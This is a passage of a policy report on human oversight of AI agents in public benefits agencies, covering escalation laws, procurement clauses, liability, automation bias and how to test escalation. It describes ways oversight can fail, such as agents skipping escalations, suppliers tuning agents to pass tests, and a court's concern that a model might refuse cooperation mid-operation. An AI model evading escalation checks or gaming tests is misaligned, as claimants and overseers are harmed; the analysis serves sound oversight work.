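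A referral is also weaker than an escalation in the sense used here. The chatbot gives the user a telephone number, but the user has to make the call. The person who answers can help with the crisis but can't restore a benefit payment. If a claimant told the benefits agent that she had no money for food and was thinking of harming herself, she might need both a crisis counsellor and a caseworker who could release her payment that day.

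These statutes place the duty on the *operator*, the company that makes the chatbot available to the public. The operator controls the conversation, so it can detect the warning and show the referral at once. The company that trained the model may never see the message, and crisis line staff don't know about it until the user calls. Giving the duty to one party also keeps the operator and its suppliers from leaving it to each other.

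The arrangement works less well for a public agency that buys its agent. A companion chatbot's operator often builds the product or can change it quickly. The benefits agency would be the operator of its agent, but it can't add a missing detector to its supplier's code. A similar statute for public services should require the developer to supply the detector and the transfer function, and the agency to staff the line. California's statute would not cover the agency's agent, because it excludes chatbots that serve only customer-service purposes.

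### Laws on stopping

Few laws require a way to stop an AI system, and those that do are a poor substitute for escalation rules. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. None of the seven fully specifies how organisations should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when they may restart the system.

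The duty to provide a way to stop a system can also appear in a different law from the one that requires human supervision. Korea provides for an "emergency shutdown" in its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which is separate from its AI Basic Act. The United States has no equivalent federal law in force, although members of Congress introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Perez finds that US state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but do not give anyone the power to halt a system.

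A legislature has to write the duty to halt an agent separately from the duty to escalate cases to humans, because halting an agent does not decide any claimant's case. Halting requires a person who can cut the agent's access, while escalation requires enough people with authority over individual cases.

### The rules compared

The table shows what each rule would mean for decisions like the benefits agency's, except for the chatbot laws, which cover a different kind of service.

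| Rule | Whom it binds | Human involvement | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Oversight suited to the use, with review and appeal where appropriate | OMB, with waivers by each agency's chief AI officer | Binding; deadline was 3 April 2026 |
| Canadian directive | Federal departments | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | Treasury Board | Binding; older systems had until 24 June 2026 |
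| GDPR Article 22 | Controllers, usually the agency | Limits on solely automated decisions, with safeguards | Data-protection authorities and courts | Binding; Commission proposed changes in 2025 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Controllers, usually the agency | Human intervention available after most automated decisions | Data-protection regulator and courts | Binding; new rules since February 2026 |
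| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers, probably including agencies | Review on request after an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable | Attorney General | Applies from 1 January 2027; court order may delay enforcement |
| Korean AI Basic Act | Developers and operators, potentially including state bodies | Human supervision of high-impact systems | Science ministry | Binding since January 2026; grace period for fines |
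| Singapore framework | Nobody | Approval at checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions | None | Voluntary |
| California's chatbot statute | Operators of companion chatbots | Referral to a crisis service | Lawsuits by injured people | Binding since January 2026 |

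## Contracts and liability between agency and supplier

None of the laws described so far requires a supplier to build an approval gate for suspensions, so a benefits agency that wants one usually has to require it in the contract. The contract also largely determines who pays if the gate fails. Model developers attach their own conditions, some of which require a government to keep a person involved.

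### Turning a principle into a clause

In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue that public bodies too often leave the design of human oversight to their suppliers. They propose turning each ethical principle into a specific requirement, and each requirement into a clause. For oversight, the buyer would specify when a person must confirm a decision, how staff can override or disable the system, where uncertain or conflicting cases go, and which controls each staff role has.

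Some of these clauses are requirements that every bidder must meet. Others are criteria for comparing bids, or conditions the system must satisfy before launch. The benefits agency could make the approval gate mandatory and score bidders on how clearly their approval screen shows two conflicting addresses. It could then refuse to launch until the gate has blocked a test suspension. If the gate were only a scoring criterion, a cheap bid without one could still win.

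Abbasi and colleagues warn that a poor interface or excessive time pressure can make an existing control unusable. Their framework is conceptual, and they have not tested it on real tenders, so nobody yet knows whether agencies that use it get better controls. But an agency will find it hard to hold a supplier to an unwritten requirement.

Very detailed clauses have a drawback too. MeriTalk reports that Amy Gleason of the US DOGE Service thinks contracts should focus on the outcome the agency wants and let teams adapt when a better method appears. For example, a clause requiring a caseworker's approval before any payment stops would still make sense after several changes of software, while one that fixed the layout of the approval screen might be out of date within a year.

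### Six clauses for the benefits agency

The figures in this table are invented, and a real agency would choose its own.

| Subject | What the contract would require |
|---|---|
| Changing a trigger | The supplier changes no trigger, threshold or default without written consent from a named agency official. That official cannot consent to removing a fixed minimum. |
| Model updates | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new model and lets the agency test it first. It may install an urgent security fix immediately if it tells the agency the same day. |
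| Logs | The agency owns the agent's logs, receives a readable copy every day and keeps it after the contract ends. |
| Response times | If an approval gate or handoff fails, the supplier responds within 30 minutes at any hour, and restores it or blocks the affected actions within four hours. |
| Acceptance tests | The agency pays the last 20% of the price only after the controls pass its tests. It repeats the tests after each update. |
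| Suspension | The agency may halt all or part of the agent's work at any time, pays nothing for the halted part and can export every open case. |

The notice period a supplier can offer depends on its contract with the model developer. If the developer can replace a model at 14 days' notice, the supplier can't reliably promise 30. The agency should ask about this before signing. It may have to accept 14 days, with the right to pause the agent until the agency has finished testing.

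The contract needs to word response times carefully because suppliers often promise a level of "uptime", the share of time the software is running. If the control that requires human approval fails, an agent could keep suspending payments while the supplier still meets its uptime target. The contract should count any failed control as an outage. The agency, however, is responsible for how long caseworkers take to review cases, unless it has hired the supplier's staff to do the reviews.

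Payment terms can also undermine the protocol. Suppose the supplier earns $2 for each report the agent completes alone and nothing for each report it escalates. If the agent escalates 20,000 reports a month, the supplier forgoes $40,000, which gives it a financial incentive to let the agent complete reports it should escalate. A flat fee for every report removes this incentive.

### The US government's standard clause

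In October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, introduced a standard clause for contracts involving large language models. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause applies to new GSA solicitations when the model is a material feature of the product and takes in or outputs government data. The supplier must provide "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability" for the contracted use.

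This binds suppliers more directly than the federal memorandum on AI, which binds only agencies. But a supplier could argue that an off switch and a log are enough, so an agency that wants an approval gate should ask for one explicitly. It should also describe the contracted use precisely, because an off switch looks much less adequate if the contract states that the agent will propose suspending income support.

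The clause covers parts of the benefits agency's list:

- **Updates.** Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists notice of model changes among the supplier's duties.
- **Logs.** The supplier must provide a summary of the steps that an agent records, along with an audit trail. But Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that logs and metadata fall outside the clause's definition of "Data Outputs", so an agency that wants to own its logs should probably say so in the contract.
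- **Response times.** The supplier has 72 hours to report a material violation after it learns of one. If a broken gate let through 1,000 suspensions a month, about 100 payments could stop in that time.
- **Suspension.** The government may suspend use of the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The June draft had allowed this only until the supplier fixed the problem.

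FedScoop also reports that if the government terminates a contract because of the supplier's failure, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, an agency that spent $800,000 on decommissioning could recover at most $500,000.

The supplier remains responsible even when it does not control the underlying model. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the June draft's duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A supplier may have no contract with such a developer. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA later required suppliers to pass duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

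That principle works well for data protection but less well for escalation. The company that trained the model may never see a claimant's file, yet it may know that the model's confidence scores are unreliable.

### What a small agency can negotiate

The law firm Baker Botts, writing about GSA's March draft, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells document analysis to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its AI model under a standard online agreement that it cannot negotiate. A small agency buying from such a company is unlikely to be able to change the model developer's terms, because the supplier itself cannot change them.

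Very large customers can get special terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's usage policy for Defense Department work had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. A town's benefits office should expect the standard policy and is unlikely to get a veto over model updates or unlimited compensation from its supplier.

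The office can still negotiate terms that cost the supplier little, such as delivery with the approval gate switched on, a final payment that depends on acceptance tests, and a one-year contract that the office can end if the controls fail. It can also set up its own payment system to reject unapproved suspensions and record each attempt, without any supplier's permission.

Small agencies can gain bargaining power by buying together. State and local governments can buy information technology through some GSA contracts, though they should check that the new clause carries over to their orders. In Europe, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model contract clauses for AI, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. If the supplier won't provide an approval gate and the office can't build one, the office should either limit the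 agent to drafting changes or not buy it.

### When the developer requires a person

Model developers' usage policies can require human involvement that the state never asked for. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including essential government services, without human review. Google's policy of December 2024 requires human supervision of automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk areas, including social welfare. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review certain consumer-facing uses in fields such as law, insurance and finance before the output is final. It does not name public benefits.

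An agency should check for newer versions of the developer's policy, then ask its supplier in writing which uses the applicable policy allows, because developers' rules differ. Google's rule concerns harmful decisions, so it would probably let an agent raise a payment on its own. Under OpenAI's rule, that depends on whether the increase counts as a high-stakes decision. If local law lets an agency decide emergency grants automatically within 24 hours, an automatic refusal could be lawful and still breach the developer's policy.

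These usage policies give claimants little protection. A claimant is not a party to the agreement and usually can't enforce it, and the developer can change it. The developer also may not know about a breach. The California court found that Anthropic could not technologically enforce its usage policy for Defense Department work and could not directly see how the department used the model. The benefits agency's own contract has the same weakness, because a promise that someone will review every suspension does not itself keep a payment going until the review happens.

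### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute over such limits reached two federal courts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) told Anthropic in late 2025 to remove all usage restrictions on its model Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, of which only the second was about keeping a person involved.

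On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

The government argued that a supplier should not set public policy. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses, because this makes operations uncertain. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a government but not a company's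 executives. If each developer set its own red lines, what the state could do would depend partly on which developer won the tender.

Anthropic argued that a company need not sell its product for uses it considers unsafe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company based its limits on what it knew about how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's military expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

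This argument is strong for autonomous weapons, because the developer's tests bear directly on whether the model is reliable enough. It is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information than its user intended, but it also argued that existing law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. Whether the law needs updating is a question for legislators.

The courts mostly ruled on the government's response to the refusal, and they disagreed. On 27 August, the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. It also noted that the department was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain under a different statute.

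Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would breach its terms. Amodei had said publicly that the company had never objected to particular military operations. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

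Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) suggested in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

GSA's March draft contract clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", overriding the supplier's safety policies, according to Baker Botts. GSA pulled back from this in its June draft, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports.

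For ordinary public services, both sides can mostly keep to their principles if the developer states its limits before the sale. The agency can then accept them or buy elsewhere. This is harder when a developer adds a limit after the agency has come to depend on the product. Even the Defense Department had completed only about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, according to MeriTalk. A benefits agency would probably find it even harder to switch suppliers quickly without delaying payments. Its contract should therefore either fix the usage limits for the whole term or require enough notice of any change for the agency to switch.

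### Who pays when an escalation fails

The 20 wrongful weekend suspensions in the earlier example caused $100,000 of harm. The claimants would normally seek redress from the agency first, because it made the decisions. A court or tribunal can usually cancel a suspension and order the agency to pay the money it withheld, but compensation for a resulting eviction is often much harder to get.

The US Constitution already requires human involvement before some benefits stop. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends a person's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to extend that rule to disability benefits. A failed approval gate could therefore violate the constitutional rights of some claimants but not others.

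Agencies have had to pay for automated mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud using an automated system. In 2022, the state's highest court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of due process, and the state settled for $20 million. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated calculations to demand repayments from benefit recipients. In 2025, the Australian government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

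Blaming the software is unlikely to help. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected this. They also argue that an organisation can't call an agent's misconduct unforeseeable when published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions. (They are promoting their own legal architecture for agents, but this argument does not depend on it.)

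The agency could then try to recover the $100,000 from its supplier. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees. If the agency pays $60,000 a year, it would bear at least $40,000 itself, even if the supplier caused the whole failure. The agency should ask for a higher limit for failures to meet a fixed minimum, and make sure that any exclusion of "indirect loss" does not cover compensation to claimants.

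Under Colorado's SB 26-189, a contract can't shift a party's liability for its own discrimination to the other party, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). So a supplier whose agent discriminates against disabled claimants can't use an indemnity to pass its liability to the agency. Because the bar covers only discrimination, the agency can still require the supplier to pay for harm from a broken approval gate that affects all claimants alike.

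Colorado also makes developers and deployers severally liable, so each pays only its own share. If a court found the supplier 70% responsible for $100,000 of harm and the supplier was bankrupt, the claimants could collect only $30,000 from the agency. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system as intended, which is another reason to describe the agent's use precisely in the contract.

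### Claims against the supplier in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if nobody was careless. A model developer can also be liable if its model is a defective component of the agent. A contract between the supplier and the agency can't remove this liability to an injured person.

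Blycha and colleagues note that the directive requires courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, and its ability to keep learning after sale, when deciding whether it is defective. A supplier that sells an agent to suspend benefits can easily foresee that a claimant will go without money if the gate fails. The directive also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

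But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. A claimant who developed severe depression after losing her income might have a claim, but one who lost three months' payments and fell behind on her rent would not, because her loss was purely financial. Victims of a missed escalation most commonly suffer this kind of loss, so the directive does little for them.

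The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped more claimants by making it easier to sue for careless use or design of AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants with financial losses must rely on national law, which may require them to prove what went wrong inside the system, and the agency's copy of the logs may be the best evidence they can get.

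American claimants may have another way to sue the supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI recruitment software had acted as the employer's agent. A benefits claimant might try a similar argument, although that ruling concerned job applicants and only let the case proceed.

### The caseworker and the moral crumple zone

The parties may also blame the caseworker who approved the suspension. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a person with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

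One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the public discussion blamed their mistakes. Elish argues that automation had also shaped those mistakes, by leaving the pilots with little practice at flying manually.

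A benefits caseworker can end up in the same position. She didn't choose the threshold, design the approval screen or decide how many colleagues would share the queue. In the earlier example, she approved a suspension because the screen left out a letter from the claimant. She may have had only two minutes to decide, with 60 other cases waiting. The log will contain her name and the time of her approval. It won't show that the letter was missing unless someone designed it to, so the agency's main evidence will make the mistake look like hers.

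The contract should require the log to record what the screen displayed, how long the caseworker had the case open and how many cases were waiting. It should also state that a caseworker's approval does not release the supplier from liability for a faulty screen or missing evidence. Without that term, a supplier could use the approval to shift the cost of its own defects to the agency.

The agency has to address its own part in the problem. Before disciplining a caseworker, it could ask whether a trained colleague with the same screen and time would have noticed the error. A caseworker who had time to read the file but approved the suspension without opening it should still be held accountable.

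## Testing whether escalation works

An agency has to test whether caseworkers catch the AI agent's mistakes and whether the right cases reach them. It can't establish either by logging a caseworker's approval for every suspension. If she approves whatever the agent proposes, the agency has followed its protocol and people still lose income they were due.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

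In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that they all assume people can do this job, and that the evidence suggests they can't. He thinks the policies may even make things worse, because a promise of human review gives officials false confidence in a faulty or controversial system and can let the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility when the system causes harm.

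Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review that justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

The second stage could take months, which seems reasonable for an agent that can stop someone's income but excessive for one that books meeting rooms. The first stage is hard to object to. Under it, the benefits agency would need results showing that its caseworkers reject mistaken suspensions when using this agent and this approval screen. Stating that a caseworker approves every suspension would not be enough.

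*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) presents a more hopeful view of human oversight and sets out four conditions for it to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A benefits caseworker would meet these conditions if she could block a suspension of benefits, could see the evidence, was alert enough to use her judgement, and was trying to get the case right rather than clear her queue. An agency can check the first two by inspecting the software. The other two depend on her workload and on what her managers reward.

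### Caseworkers given wrong advice

Recent experiments support part of Green's argument. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. Language models generated the suggestions, and the researchers chose in advance which ones each caseworker would see, to set the chatbot's accuracy at levels from 53% to 100%.

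The suggestions helped overall. Caseworkers got 49% of the questions right on their own and 76% with the most accurate chatbots. But a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points, on questions that the control group got right 38% of the time. On easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group had answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. (Only four of the questions in this comparison were easy, so that estimate is rough.)

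The caseworkers also could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship, and they followed poor chatbots about as often as good ones. If a supplier's update made the benefits agent much less reliable, its caseworkers might therefore keep approving at the same rate.

Caseworkers must also have rejected many correct suggestions, because they answered only 65% of hard questions correctly even when all the chatbot's suggestions were right. A benefits caseworker who distrusts the agent could wrongly cancel an increase that a claimant was due.

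These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. They spent less than 40 seconds on a typical question, no real person's income was at stake, and 37% of them failed a demanding attention check. A benefits caseworker might do better with the full file and 15 minutes, but might not with two minutes and 60 cases waiting.

The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An approval screen that accepts a suspension with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it will probably have the same effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for a reason in both cases and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see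 the system's recommendation.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. When experts did work similar to their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

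*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied real decisions at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault had caused a screening tool to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information about the family from the call, which gave them a basis for disagreeing.

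A well-designed tool can also make reviewers faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check default judgments, which courts can enter when a defendant has not responded. The assistant pointed reviewers to the relevant passages in the documents. Across 204 paired results, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with the assistant and worked 24% to 34% faster.

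Green's first claim therefore looks too strong as a general rule. People sometimes catch a machine's mistakes, and how often depends on their expertise, their time and what the screen shows them. But this variation supports his demand for evidence, because an agency can't assume that its caseworkers are more like the hotline staff than like the ones in Los Angeles.

### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits scandal

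Three well-documented failures show what can go wrong outside an experiment. The systems used data matching, fixed rules and, in the Netherlands, a risk-scoring model, but none involved an AI agent.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income benefit recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient did not supply payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while she was out of work.

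Compliance officers had previously looked into such differences themselves and could ask employers for records. The royal commission into the scheme found in 2023 that Robodebt had removed most of this work and left recipients to disprove their debts. The designers had therefore taken out the trigger. The government also ignored its own lawyers, who advised in 2014 that averaging income this way was inconsistent with the law, and a tribunal that later overturned individual debts on the same ground. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

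A duty on developers to supply an approval gate would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because the department that ran the scheme had also designed it and had already decided that it did not want one. A statute that expressly barred the department from raising a debt without an officer's decision would have been harder to get around, and would have given recipients a clear argument in their first appeal.

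Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the automated system behind its false fraud accusations, in October 2013. According to records from the lawsuits that followed, the system sent questionnaires to people whose claims looked inconsistent. Many went to online accounts that people no longer checked. If someone didn't reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any employee making the decision. The penalty could reach four times the disputed sum, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

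MiDAS also should have had a trigger that sent a case to a person when the claimant did not respond. But staff involvement alone was not enough to prevent false findings. In 2017 the agency reported that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff played some part. Staff therefore let through thousands of false accusations. The difference between the two rates does not measure how much staff helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

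Of the three failures, a duty on developers would most likely have reduced this one, because private contractors built the system. A law could have required them to deliver it with a gate on fraud findings already switched on, and to route unanswered questionnaires to an employee. The 44% figure suggests that the agency would also have needed to test what its employees did with those cases.

Humans were involved throughout the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax office demanded that parents repay a whole year's allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over small errors or missing documents. A risk model selected applications for staff to examine. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax office's use of applicants' nationality in this model was unlawful and discriminatory.

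The system had a trigger, but it sent the wrong people for scrutiny. The staff who examined them applied an all-or-nothing rule that the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019, and they had little authority to reduce a demand that was out of proportion to the mistake. Managers also ignored warnings. A legal adviser at the tax office wrote in 2017 that the office had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them, and the national ombudsman criticised its conduct that same year. A parliamentary committee published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

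An approval gate would have changed little here, since staff were already involved. A duty to disclose which characteristics the model used might have helped if the disclosure had gone to a regulator or the public. Telling only the deployer, the tax office, would have been useless because it already knew.

An agency that takes all its test cases from its protocol will find failures to follow the protocol, but it won't find situations where the protocol should require escalation and doesn't. Robodebt, for example, would have passed a test of whether the software followed its own rules, because those rules did not send cases to an officer. Some test cases should therefore come from the law, past complaints and people who represent claimants.

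### What current rules leave open

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, analysed 37 UK and EU documents on how public bodies or their suppliers should check AI. Both the UK and EU documents call for testing before use, monitoring, and human review where the stakes are high, but they mostly let the organisation that does the testing choose the measures and pass marks. For example, the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but does not specify the numbers.

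A UK testing framework comes closest to covering escalation tests. It recommends testing handover triggers, override mechanisms, and whether non-technical staff can recognise invented or biased output. Its illustrative pass mark is that reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That may suit meeting summaries, but if an agency used it for escalation, an agent could miss almost one in five cases that needed a person and still pass. Yorke also found that the UK documents seldom specify what should follow a failed check.

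Her experiment shows how much these open choices can matter. She had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Her eight configurations differed in details such as whether the model was given examples or reasoned before answering. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration.

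She then applied one review rule to all eight, sending any answer with a score below 0.99 to a person. The share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. At those rates, between 900 and 41,000 of the benefits agency's 100,000 monthly reports would go to caseworkers, and a team of 11 can review 5,280.

The lowest figure came from a configuration in which the model reasoned step by step before answering. Its scores were close to 1 for almost everything, including answers that disagreed with the human coders. Yorke warns that the score may not have reflected confidence in the final answer, because her method could read it from an earlier point in the text. She also studied only one task and one model. But a supplier that added a reasoning step to the benefits agent could also read the score from the wrong place, and the unchanged threshold of 0.97 would then catch almost nothing.

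A test report can also mislead by leaving out cases. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the accuracy of her main configuration rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no answers had changed. A supplier that drops "ambiguous" cases from an escalation test removes the ones that most need a person. The report should therefore state how many cases the tester excluded and why.

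### Seeding cases that must escalate

The benefits agency can test its protocol with invented cases. Half should be cases that need to go to a person, such as a report that a partner has moved out when the housing record disagrees. The other half should be routine, such as a change of address that every record supports. Two experienced caseworkers should agree on the correct outcome for each case before the test starts. In a similar check by Gosciak and colleagues, two experts confirmed the answer to each question.

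Each test case should run through a copy of the live system that cannot pay or write to anyone, and continue until a caseworker opens it. A test that ends when the agent marks a case for escalation will miss a handoff that sends cases to an inbox nobody reads. The supplier should not see the test cases beforehand, because it could adjust the agent to pass them without improving how it handles other cases.

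Abbasi and colleagues recommend that representative users run through such scenarios. A specialist who helped configure the approval screen may find a missing letter that an ordinary caseworker would overlook. The test messages should be representative too, because messages written by the agency's own staff will probably contain few of the spelling mistakes and half-finished explanations that real claimants send.

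Five measures cover most of what the agency needs to know.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Cases that should have reached a person and did not, divided by all the cases that should have | A low average can hide one trigger that often fails |
| Needless escalations | Routine cases that went to a person, divided by all routine cases | A low rate is easy to achieve by escalating too little |
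| Time to a person | Time from the trigger until an authorised caseworker opens the case | An average hides the longest waits |
| Override rate | Proposals that caseworkers change or reject, divided by all those they review | It falls when the agent improves, but also when caseworkers stop reading |
| Seeded errors caught | Planted wrong proposals that caseworkers correct, divided by all those planted | Caseworkers may recognise an invented case |

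The agency needs the first two together, because an agent that escalated every report would never miss one. It should break both down by type of claimant where the law allows. As the Dutch case shows, needless escalations can burden claimants as well as add cost. If the agent sends routine reports to a caseworker far more often when the claimant is foreign-born, those claimants wait longer and face more questions than others who reported the same change.

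The agency should report the longest time a case waited to reach a person and the time within which 95% of cases reached one. It also has to repeat this measurement in live use, because a test in a quiet week with staff on hand will make waits look shorter than they are.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the agent misses a share *m* of the cases that should reach a person. The chance that it misses none of *n* independent test cases is:

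**(1 − m)ⁿ**

If an agent misses 1% of the cases it should escalate, the chance that it misses none in 300 independent test cases is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So if the agency sees no misses in 300 such cases, it can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is under about 1%. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of cases closely approximates this upper limit for any reasonably large test. A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

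Even a 1% miss rate may be too high. If 5,000 reports a month should reach a caseworker, 50 claimants a month would have cases that nobody sees. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 test cases without a miss.

The result also holds only for the mix of cases in the test. If the agency divides its 300 cases equally among the protocol's five triggers, each trigger gets 60. No misses in 60 cases shows only that the miss rate is under about 5%, so the agent might still overlook one in 20 claimants who say they are in danger. To support the 1% claim for each trigger, the agency would need 300 cases per trigger, or 1,500 in all. None of these figures applies to real claimants who describe their trouble in ways that the test cases do not.

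The 300 cases must be independent. Three hundred versions of the same conflict between two addresses mostly repeat a single test, and running 60 cases five times each does not produce 300 independent cases. Repeats are still useful for checking whether the agent is consistent. When Yorke ran one configuration five times without changing any setting, 5.42% of the questions received a different label at least once. An agent could likewise escalate a case on Monday and miss it on Tuesday. The agency should rerun some of its cases several times and treat a miss in any run as a failure.

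Triggers that ordinary software enforces need a different kind of test. If the payment system rejects one unapproved suspension, it will almost certainly reject the next 299. The agency learns more by trying other ways to withhold the payment, such as setting it to zero, moving its start date to next year, or sending the request through another tool.

### Testing the caseworkers

The agency can test whether review works by planting wrong proposals in the caseworkers' ordinary queue. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The caseworkers should know that the agency plants cases, but not which ones. The software must block any action on a planted case.

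Reviewing 100 planted errors a month, at 15 minutes each, would take 25 hours, a small part of the time the agency's 11 caseworkers have available. If they catch 70, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. A fall to 65 the next month might be chance, but a fall to 46 would need an explanation.

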